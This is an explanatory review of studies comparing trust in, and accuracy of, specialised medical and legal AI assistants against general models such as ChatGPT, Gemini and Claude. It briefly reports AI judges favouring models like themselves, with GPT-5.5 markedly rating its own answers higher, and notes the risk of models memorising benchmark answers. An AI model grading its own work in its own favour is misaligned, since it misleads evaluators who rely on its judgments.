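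The university's chatbot ran GPT-4o by default, as ChatGPT did at the time. The university had not trained the model further and had instructed it only that it was a helpful assistant. Users could switch to other models, and 41% of the 116 had done so, but the results were similar among those who never had.

On a five-point scale, the 116 respondents rated their trust in the university's chatbot at 3.60 and in ChatGPT at 3.08. They also reported fewer hallucinations from the university's chatbot (3.23 against 3.85) and were far less concerned about its privacy (2.38 against 3.61). But they rated the two almost equally useful (4.01 against 3.98) and said they were about equally careful to check for false statements. The questions about checking didn't form a reliable scale, so the survey could have missed a modest difference in behaviour.

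To check whether users were right about the hallucinations, Hannig and colleagues put 50 questions from TruthfulQA to both systems. The test uses questions that can lead people, and models trained on what people write, to repeat common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. The researchers suggest that users may be noticing fewer hallucinations in the system that produces more of them.

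The samples are too small to support this. If both systems had the same true error rate of 44%, the average of the two results, their scores on 50 questions each would still differ by six or more false answers about a quarter of the time. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.23 in a two-proportion test), and the university chatbot's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points lower than ChatGPT's to 31 points higher.

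Because both systems faced the same questions, comparing their answers question by question could be a more sensitive test. But the difference would meet the usual threshold for statistical significance only if ChatGPT had correctly answered every question that the university's chatbot did, plus six more. If the university's chatbot had correctly answered even one question that ChatGPT got wrong, the *p*-value would rise to about 0.07.

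The researchers also used HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations in answers given to it. Over 10,000 examples, the university's chatbot was right 71.9% of the time and ChatGPT 70.1%. The gap is small, though with so many examples it is probably not due to chance. The test also doesn't measure how often either chatbot hallucinates in its own answers.

Neither test shows that the university's chatbot was clearly more or less truthful, so the tests neither support nor refute users' belief that it hallucinated less. The 116 users may have asked the two systems for different things. They used the university's chatbot almost entirely for work or study, but used ChatGPT for private purposes as well. More of them used ChatGPT to search for information (67% against 53%), which is when people are most likely to notice a false statement.

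There were also real differences between the systems that could justify different levels of trust:

- The university kept its users' conversations out of model training, processed the data within the EU and restricted access to its own network.
- It set the temperature to 0, though the TruthfulQA results give no sign that this reduced hallucinations.
- ChatGPT offered voice input, web search and file uploads, and the university's chatbot did not.

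Privacy may explain much of the trust gap. Hannig and colleagues measured trust with four questions covering trust in general and the system's purpose, process and performance. Someone who knows that the university won't let anyone train a model on their conversations has a good reason, unrelated to accuracy, to score its chatbot higher on purpose and process. People who worried less about privacy tended to trust the university's chatbot more (the correlation between privacy concerns and trust was −0.48). Many people also found the two systems equally useful, which suggests that they weren't crediting the university's with better answers in general.

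Hannig and colleagues checked whether trust in the university explained the gap. People who trusted the university more also trusted its chatbot more, but their trust in ChatGPT was higher by about the same amount. If the logo transferred trust from the university to its chatbot, the gap should have been wider among people who trusted the university more. The study found no such difference, although 116 participants may have been too few to detect one.

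The gap in trust between the university's chatbot and ChatGPT also didn't clearly depend on whether people understood what they were using. In a five-question quiz about the university's chatbot, 43% got two or fewer questions right. One question was whether the university had trained any of the models it offered, which it hadn't. People who did well on the quiz still trusted the university's chatbot more than ChatGPT, so confusion about who built the model doesn't fully explain the gap.

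So the survey doesn't show that a brand raises trust by itself. People trusted the branded chatbot more, but it also had stronger privacy, different features and different uses. The brand identified the institution providing the chatbot, not expertise in law, medicine or any other field. Even if the brand caused the entire difference in trust, calling a product a legal or medical AI might not have the same effect.

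### Judging one tool or comparing two

Hannig and colleagues also collected ratings from 70 people who regularly used only the university's chatbot and 217 who regularly used only ChatGPT. The table shows these ratings alongside those from the 116 people who used both.

| Average rating (1–5) | University's chatbot, people who used both | ChatGPT, people who used both | University's chatbot, people who used only this | ChatGPT, people who used only this |
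|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Perceived hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | 3.40 | 3.75 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | 2.47 | 3.17 |

The trust gap was 0.52 among people who used both systems (rough 95% interval 0.40 to 0.66), but 0.06 between the separate groups who used only one (−0.15 to 0.27). Sampling error is unlikely to explain this difference. Landrum and colleagues' participants also judged a single source each, and in both cases people rated the two AI systems about equally.

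Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people judge options side by side, and separate evaluation when they judge one alone. The two can give different results because some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Most people don't know whether a 400-lumen torch is bright, but if they see it next to a 200-lumen torch, they can tell it is brighter and will probably pay more for it. If they see it alone, they are more likely to go by something they can judge, such as how solid it feels.

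Specialisation may be hard to judge without a comparison. Someone who reads that a chatbot was custom-trained on medical data may not know how much difference the training makes, and will judge the advice mainly by whether it sounds right, as Landrum and colleagues' participants seem to have done. If the chatbot is shown beside ChatGPT, its training becomes an obvious reason to prefer it. Chernev's specialised products likewise had an advantage only when students saw them beside an all-in-one product.

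In the university data, people who used both systems also trusted the university's chatbot more than its exclusive users did, and trusted ChatGPT less than its exclusive users did. This fits an effect of comparison, since each system would make the other look more extreme. The gaps in perceived hallucinations and privacy concerns were also wider among people who used both, but they were still present between the groups that used only one. Perhaps privacy is easier to judge without a comparison, since users who have to log in through the university's network are reminded of it each time.

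This account has serious problems, however. The most serious is that people chose which systems to use. Someone who deeply distrusts ChatGPT is unlikely to use nothing else, so ChatGPT's exclusive users may rate it well because few people who distrust it are among them. Students also made up only 19% of those who used both systems, compared with half of everyone surveyed. Either fact could shrink the gap between the separate groups, even if comparing the systems had no effect on how people rated them.

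The order of the questions is another problem. Everyone who used both chatbots rated the university's first, because the survey software allowed no other order. When they then rated ChatGPT, some may have marked it down just to show that they saw a difference between the two.

The older research is also mixed. People rated the specialist televisions and shop assistants higher without any side-by-side comparison, so comparison isn't always necessary. Perhaps people respond to a specialist label on its own when the alternative is an unknown generalist, but need a comparison when the alternative is as familiar as ChatGPT. Or perhaps some of the older effects were due to chance, since the shopping experiments were far smaller than Landrum and colleagues'.

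An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to judge the AI nurse alone, ChatGPT alone, or both in random order, with advice of equal quality. If comparison matters, people who judge both should rate the AI nurse higher than ChatGPT, but the two should get similar ratings from people who judge only one. The first rating from each person who judges both would provide a further check. If these people don't know that a second system is coming, their first rating is effectively a separate evaluation, so the gap should appear only after they have seen both systems.

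If the AI nurse shows no advantage even when people see it beside ChatGPT, comparison is the wrong explanation, and ChatGPT's familiarity or people's high opinion of general models becomes more likely. The university's result would then have to come from something else, such as privacy or the institution's reputation. To find out which, a university could give some users its chatbot with the logo and others the chatbot without it, keeping the model, settings, features and privacy terms the same. A third group could use both versions.

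People make both kinds of judgment in practice. A hospital committee choosing between products judges them together. A nurse who finds one assistant installed on the ward computer may judge it on its own, unless they also have ChatGPT on their phone. If the comparison account is right, a specialist name would affect trust most when someone is choosing what to buy, and less once people are using the product. These studies don't establish whether the name also affects reliance, because Hannig and colleagues used people's reports of their own behaviour, and Landrum and colleagues' participants had no decision to make.

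### Labels on inaccurate advice

None of these experiments shows whether a specialist label protects or reduces people's trust in a tool that gives bad advice. Even the surprising advice in Landrum and colleagues' experiment was medically accurate. Landrum told Dolan that the biggest caveat was that they had studied how people evaluate advice, not whether people can tell when it is wrong. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected factual errors in their messages before showing them to anyone.

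People seem to overtrust AI advice even without a specialist label. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that lay people considered AI-generated medical answers as valid as doctors' answers, despite the AI answers' low accuracy. A plausible answer may earn so much trust that a label can add little. If so, finding that a label has no effect wouldn't show that trust is warranted, since people could be trusting both labelled and unlabelled tools too much.

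One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a design close to the one needed to test this. It varied whether an adviser was a human or a language model and whether the adviser was helpful. A version for specialised tools would compare an "AI nurse" with ChatGPT instead of a human with a language model.

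## Are specialised medical assistants more accurate than general models?

The studies published in 2026 disagree about whether specialised medical assistants are more accurate than general models such as ChatGPT. In one, clinicians rated general models above OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants made for their profession. In another, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to all three general models they compared it with. On NOHARM, a safety benchmark, four clinical assistants made fewer dangerous errors than the general models.

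The studies used different questions, marking methods and product versions. Together they suggest that by mid-2026 the best clinical assistants were somewhat more accurate than general models on the questions doctors ask about patients. But the lead depended on the task and may already have changed.

### How the assistants find their answers

OpenEvidence is a search engine and chatbot that answers clinicians' questions from medical journals. UpToDate Expert AI is an assistant attached to UpToDate, a long-established clinical reference work. Both combine a language model with retrieval, but neither company has published the full design. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* says OpenEvidence draws on 35 million licensed publications and rejects answers without proper sources. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors* that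 smaller models trained on medical literature beat large general ones in medicine. If OpenEvidence uses such models, it is partly purpose-built and not only a general model with retrieval added.

If a doctor asks whether a patient with failing kidneys can take a certain antibiotic, a retrieval system typically searches its collection and ranks passages by how closely they match the question, often comparing meanings as well as exact words. It then puts the question and the top few passages into the model's instructions, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with citations.

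The passages can help because they may be newer than anything in the model's training data, and they may contain an exact dose that the model would otherwise get wrong. The doctor can also open the source and check.

But a bad search can make a good model's answers worse. If the system finds an outdated guideline, or a trial in adults when the patient is a child, the model may rely on it even though it would have answered correctly from memory. The search may also rank a passage containing a crucial warning too low to include it. Even with a good source, the model can misreport what it says. In July 2026, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the strength of the evidence cited under each answer. That should help doctors notice when a claim rests on weak research, but a high grade for a source doesn't show that the answer describes it correctly.

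General models can also search the web. In both studies in which doctors rated answers, the researchers switched on web search for the general models. The studies therefore compared whole products, including the sources each one searches, and did not test answers with retrieval against answers without it.

### General models ahead

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) reported the result in favour of general models in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, in three stages.

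The first stage used 500 MedQA questions, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam and have one right answer each. The second stage used 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with a marking scheme for each. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer met the scheme's criteria.

The third stage, the closest to real work, used 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York health system, had typed into the institution's private version of GPT. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer. This stage also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and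 Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the clinicians' ratings come from the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the study.

| System | MedQA (% right) | HealthBench (%) | Clinicians' queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
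| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On the exam questions, Gemini got 13 of 500 wrong, OpenEvidence 52 and UpToDate 58. On the real queries, the three general models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which are sold to support clinical decisions, and the free summary that Google shows to anyone. The three general models did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the three lower-scoring systems.

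The raters often disagreed on the exact mark for an answer, but seldom by more than one point. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was low, between 0.10 and 0.20. These disagreements average out over many answers, and all 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

It is less clear what the clinical tools got wrong. The systems did not differ significantly in how often raters flagged harmful content or hallucinations, though 100 queries are too few to reveal modest differences in rare events. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge".

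The researchers' breakdown of the errors fits this only partly. Raters left 101 optional notes on low-scoring answers, which the researchers later sorted by type, sometimes giving one note several labels. OpenEvidence received 52 labels and Gemini 8. Only 4 of OpenEvidence's labels were for factual errors, compared with 3 each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. Another 13 were for disorganised answers. But 15 were for incomplete content and 12 were for leaving out something critical to safety, which is more serious than poor writing because a doctor could miss a dangerous interaction.

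UpToDate's problem was instead that it refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. If raters gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's. If they gave some refusals higher marks, that average was lower. A tool that answers well and gives no answer when its collection has nothing relevant may be quite safe for a doctor who can look elsewhere, even if it has the lowest average score.

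### What the critics said

OpenEvidence and UpToDate criticised the study, and OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract it. The journal's reviewers had already raised several of the same points. Some of the criticisms are good, particularly those of the study's first two stages.

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a general model may have seen the test questions and answers during training. One reviewer objected that the researchers hadn't ruled this out, and Kucharski recounts in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence later made the same complaint. The researchers' main reply was the third stage, which they added after the first round of review. It used clinicians' queries that had never been public, and the general models still came out ahead. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but earlier exposure to the questions may still have widened the gaps on the public tests.

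The test dates also favour the general models on MedQA and HealthBench. An earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the revision, the researchers replaced these with newer models, which they ran in February 2026, but kept the clinical tools' answers from September and November 2025. They ran every system in the same month only for the clinicians' queries.

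*AI judges may give higher marks to models like themselves.* In the first version, a single OpenAI model marked the answers to HealthBench, an OpenAI test, and an OpenAI model came top. The researchers replaced that judge with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models being tested. The reviewer called this an improvement but pointed out that the marking was still circular. The researchers agreed, and now treat the clinicians' ratings as their primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. OpenEvidence also complained that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices, and gave an example in which it lost 20% for not using a particular email header.

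*The set of real queries is small and has not been fully released.* UpToDate criticised it as limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers released only their marking guide and some sample questions. Another weakness is that the queries came from people using a version of GPT. If clinicians ask a general chatbot different questions than they ask a medical search engine, this set tests OpenEvidence on the kind of questions people ask a chatbot.

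*Doctors may prefer fluent prose.* In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, said she wasn't surprised that clinicians had a better experience with general models, because those models are more conversational. A reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the researchers declined because both affect how useful an answer is at work.

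Clarity alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If the overall score is a simple average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three. GPT-5.2 and Gemini would each have needed a clarity score above 4, the maximum, to have done no better than that on those three, and Claude would have needed 3.96. But this assumes that raters judged each dimension separately. In the television experiment that Reeves and Nass describe, a label improved people's opinion even of the picture, and a well-organised answer might similarly look more correct than it is.

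*The researchers tested the clinical tools through a web page.* They queried the general models through an API, which lets software send questions to a model directly, but they had no API for the clinical tools and had to type the questions into a browser. A product's web page may shorten answers or add hidden instructions. The NOHARM researchers later tested some clinical products both ways, and the browser results were worse in every case where they could compare. The dates of those tests differed by up to two months, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the browser may have lowered the clinical tools' scores in the earlier test. Testing through a browser is still realistic, since doctors use the browser too.

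*The researchers may have had a motive.* OpenEvidence said publicly that members of the team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that after it declined, "this paper coincidentally appeared". Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and its institution required. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the team had a motive. A motive could have influenced the design, such as the choice of questions, but it is less likely to have influenced the ratings, because the 12 clinicians didn't know which system they were rating.

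Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, both found the clinicians' ratings the most compelling part of the study, which seems right. The exam and HealthBench scores are rather weak evidence about the clinical tools of 2026, but the ratings are decent evidence that a general model would have served doctors at one institution better for the questions they were already asking such a model.

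### OpenEvidence ahead

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, using 620 questions that US doctors submitted to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Typical questions were how large a lung nodule must be to count as a mass, and whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy. For each question, a doctor from the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers side by side and said which was better and by how much. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and 149 doctors in 36 states made 1,156 comparisons.

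The main measure is the win difference, (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons, which ranges from −100% to 100%. For example, doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and the rest were ties, so its win difference was about 30 points. The table shows each system's win difference against the other three combined, as judged by doctors who saw the answers without citations.

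| Win difference (points) | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the doctors and paid those who took part. But none of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and they fixed the statistical analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. Unlike Vishwanath and colleagues, they also released all the questions, answers and ratings.

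The survey's weakest point is who answered it. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 (1.2%) finished. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts, and people who like a product may be more willing to answer its maker's emails. They might also recognise the style of its answers. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for different groups of raters and answers.

| Comparison | OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy |
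|---|---|
| Main analysis, text only | +24.7 |
| Text with citations | +35.7 |
| Counting only "much better" and "much worse" | +9.6 |
| HealthBench questions instead | +14.1 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was the longer one | +35.9 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was the shorter one | +17.2 |
| Raters with an OpenEvidence account | +33.8 |
| Raters without one | +22.6 |

(The rows on length and accounts combine doctors who saw citations with doctors who didn't.)

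Familiarity may have helped OpenEvidence, but doctors without accounts also preferred it. Answer length affected the results too, though OpenEvidence still won when its answer was shorter. Length mattered more to GPT-5.5's poor results. Its answer was shorter 83% of the time, and when its answer was longer, it won on accuracy about as often as it lost. GPT-5.5 might have given a better answer if a doctor had asked for more detail, and the researchers note that they gave the general models little prompting.

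The row on citations is relevant to trust as well as accuracy. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 11 points larger when the sources were shown, although sources don't change whether the text is right. Different doctors saw the two versions, and the difference is only just larger than chance would explain. Citations may have helped raters spot errors. They may also have revealed which system was which, or made the same statements look more accurate.

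Ratings like these measure how accurate an answer seems to an expert, which isn't quite the same as how accurate it is. Doctors took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and judge them on five dimensions, which left little time to look anything up. The same caution applies to Vishwanath and colleagues' raters. A doctor may also prefer the better of two correct answers, so a win doesn't mean the other answer was wrong. When only strong preferences counted, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to under 10 points.

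### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that each kind of system does best on the questions its own users ask. Vishwanath and colleagues used questions put to a version of GPT and found that GPT and its rivals did better, while Feng and colleagues used questions put to OpenEvidence and found that OpenEvidence did better. Feng and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also suggest that the results may differ because their study had more raters and matched doctors to their own specialties.

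The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the first study, AI judges graded answers with a marking scheme, and OpenEvidence scored 62.6% while GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%. In the second, doctors directly compared answers to a sample of HealthBench questions and rated OpenEvidence the most accurate. The samples differed, and the second study used a version of OpenEvidence that was about nine months newer. But the opposite results on the same benchmark suggest that the marking method and the version matter at least as much as the source of the questions.

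Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs the doctors had seen. The AI judges mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best but disagreed with the doctors about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility, which supports the reviewer who distrusted the HealthBench panel. But the judges' general preference for OpenEvidence counts against the idea that AI judges will always put general models first.

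### Dangerous errors

Ratings of how accurate an assistant seems can miss what a patient most needs it to get right, which is whether its advice would help or harm them. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tried to measure this directly in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated July 2026). They took 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and altered the details to hide the patients' identities. Panels of doctors then rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do.

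In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to a cancer drug infusion and was due her next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion. Gemini's advice was an error of commission, meaning a harmful recommendation. Failing to mention the allergist would have been an error of omission.

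The main score combines the two kinds of error. Precision, *P*, is the share of an assistant's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall, *R*, is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. The score is 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). An assistant with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 would score 0.72, so high precision can't make up for low recall. Wu and colleagues weight the actions by severity, counting a severe harm 24 times as much as a mild one.

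One study tested 20 recent language models and four clinical assistants that use retrieval. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error with the potential for severe harm. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases. The clinical assistants had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they outscored the best four general models.

This was a change from the first version in December 2025, in which a specialised model had beaten the best general one by a very narrow margin. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers noted that earlier result and asked Vishwanath and colleagues to discuss why their own was different.

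When Wu and colleagues told the systems in the prompt to give complete answers, the general models improved and the clinical assistants got worse, presumably because the assistants' makers had already written instructions for this sort of work. The clinical assistants were ahead with or without this instruction. All the systems did worse when the researchers changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice, for example by adding an irrelevant old illness to the notes. The clinical assistants' performance fell less, which is evidence that they are more reliable as well as more accurate on average.

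NOHARM is the best evidence in favour of the clinical assistants, because doctors decided what counted as harmful regardless of how any particular answer was written. The set-up also didn't obviously favour the assistants, since general models generated the list of possible actions and marked the answers. Their marking agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

Wu and colleagues' study has limits. The marking was strict about omissions, so an assistant could lose points for advice it had implied but not stated. The cases are mostly puzzling outpatient problems, not emergencies. They also had to ask companies for API access, so firms that doubted their product could decline to take part.

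The ranking within the clinical group is much less informative. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Doximity's assistant, Ask, came first in July, ahead of OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Nadler objected that a rigorous study wouldn't let AI systems with perfect memories request re-tests. His concern is fair in principle, but Wu and colleagues checked whether any system did much better on the cases they had made public than on the private ones, and found no sign of memorisation. They also found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four clinical assistants, so the ranking gives neither company strong grounds to claim that its assistant is better.

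More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which may matter more to doctors than the ranking. A doctor might notice a wrong dose, but nothing in an incomplete answer shows that something is missing.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 generalist doctors wrote plans for some of the same cases. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those restricted to conventional resources, but they often left out good suggestions from the model and scored below the best models working alone. A tool's advantage in accuracy may therefore shrink when doctors use it to treat patients.

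### A health brand on a general model

OpenEvidence has its own collection and, according to its founder, its own models. ChatGPT Health is a less specialised health service that OpenAI offers on top of its general model. Kucharski describes a paper in *Nature Health* in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the seriousness of 52% of situations that needed emergency care.

OpenAI replied that the researchers had used invented scenarios, demanded a multiple-choice answer after a single message and prevented the model from asking questions. It said the errors came from only two clinical scenarios, and about 85% came from one of them. When OpenAI reran the test and let the model respond naturally, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. Researchers at Macquarie University also argued that the result depended heavily on the format of the test.

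If two scenarios produced all the errors, 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail people in general. But OpenAI's figure measures how often the model asked a question, not how often it then sent the person to hospital, and some people in an emergency won't stay to answer. These figures also don't show whether the health version is more accurate than ordinary ChatGPT, which would require testing both on the same cases in the same format.

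### Which tasks favour which system

The evidence favours OpenEvidence for looking up a fact with a source. Feng and colleagues' questions were largely of this kind, and OpenEvidence's biggest lead was in the quality of its sources. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple matters such as a drug dose, and takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion.

NOHARM supports only half of that division, though many doctors would find it sensible. Its cases were hard enough that a doctor wrote to a specialist, and the clinical assistants did better on them. (Rodman is one of NOHARM's senior researchers.) A general model may still be better for thinking a case through over several messages, but none of these comparisons tested that. General models also do better with careful instructions, so a doctor who writes a good prompt can expect a smaller gap than one who types a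 single line.

General models look stronger on the mixed requests that hospital staff make of a chatbot, where much of what staff want is a clear, well-organised answer. MedQA exam questions no longer separate the best systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% in February, and Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin scored 100% in September.

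Specialised training helps with some kinds of input more than others. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a fairly small medical model from Google, beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images. Results with text are less favourable. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, one version of MedGemma often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The models also differed in size and age, so medical training may still help, but it didn't make up for those differences.

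### How long a ranking lasts

OpenEvidence's exam results show that a published score may be a poor guide to the product doctors use. In the summer of 2025 the company announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE* reported. That September, Vishwanath and colleagues put exam-style questions to the product through its web page, and it got 89.6% right. The two tests used different questions, and the perfect score may have come from a more advanced model than the one behind the web page.

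Something similar could happen with Darwin. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin is a research preview for institutional partners and researchers. OpenEvidence released three other models for clinicians, and Darwin's perfect score does not show how accurate those models are. OpenEvidence had also dismissed MedQA, among other tests, in June, saying that models had already seen the answers.

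General models change just as fast. When *Nature Medicine* published its comparison on 12 June 2026, the general models' answers were four months old and the clinical tools' exam answers were at least seven months old. Within days, Feng and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 instead of the versions ranked in that comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. By July, the NOHARM comparison included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, published in November, used the even newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

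So a ranking of medical assistants seems to stay current for a few months at most, less time than a journal takes to review it. A hospital can find out which version of GPT or Claude a study used, but Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026, because no version number was available.

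## Are specialised legal research tools more accurate than general models?

In 2024, AI research tools from the two dominant US legal publishers gave fewer false answers than GPT-4, but far more than their advertising suggested. By July 2025, ChatGPT with web search was about as accurate as three specialised products from smaller companies, although it cited weaker sources. Both comparisons are old by AI standards, and neither shows how the big publishers' current tools compare with current general models.

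### "Hallucination-free" citations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, supplied lawyers with cases and statutes long before they added AI. Business Law Today (2024) calls them the "gold standard" in legal research, so lawyers had some reason to expect a lot from the companies' AI tools. Advertising encouraged those expectations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

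Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no clear evidence for any of these claims and ran the first independent test of them. They registered 202 questions in March 2024, before putting them to the tools, so they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general questions of law, some from bar exam practice papers. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or date, and 30 questions asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 rested on a false premise; one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

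The researchers marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was *incorrect* or *misgrounded*, meaning that it cited a source that doesn't support it. If the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, "No" is incorrect, and "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. "Yes" with no citation or a refusal to answer is incomplete, which didn't count as a hallucination. To count as accurate, an answer had to be right and properly supported.

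The GPT-4 figure in the table comes from a research review, LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 43% |

All three specialised tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, and Lexis+ AI less than half as often. But Lexis+ AI still gave a false or unsupported answer to about one question in six, and Westlaw to about one in three, so a lawyer who took "hallucination-free" at face value would have been misled.

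Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, both made by Thomson Reuters, lose most of their advantage over GPT-4 if we exclude incomplete answers. The hallucination rate is then about 44% for Westlaw and 45% for Ask Practical Law AI, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI gave so many incomplete answers because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes.

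GPT-4 had no web search or other retrieval, so it had to cite cases from memory. The researchers also told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to invent cases. The test therefore compares tools that have a legal database with a model that can't look anything up.

Westlaw's result is especially informative because its tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so comparing it with GPT-4 alone nearly isolates the effect of Westlaw's additions. They seem to have cut the hallucination rate from 43% to 33%, a difference that is barely statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.04, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent). Westlaw's answers were also longer than those of Lexis+ AI, averaging 350 words against 219, and a longer answer has more room for at least one mistake.

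### A real case, wrongly described

In one answer, Westlaw's tool stated that when a lender takes the collateral for a fraudulent loan (the property that secured it), this counts as a return of "any part" of the loan money. It said the Supreme Court established this in *Robers v. United States*. *Robers* is a real 2014 decision that interprets this phrase, but the Court reached the opposite conclusion. It held that the phrase refers to the money the banks lost, not to the collateral.

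A lawyer who looked up the citation would find a real Supreme Court case on the right subject, with the right phrase in it, and could discover the error only by reading what the Court decided. An invented case is much easier to catch because a search for it finds nothing. Magesh and colleagues therefore think errors like this one are potentially more dangerous than fabricated cases.

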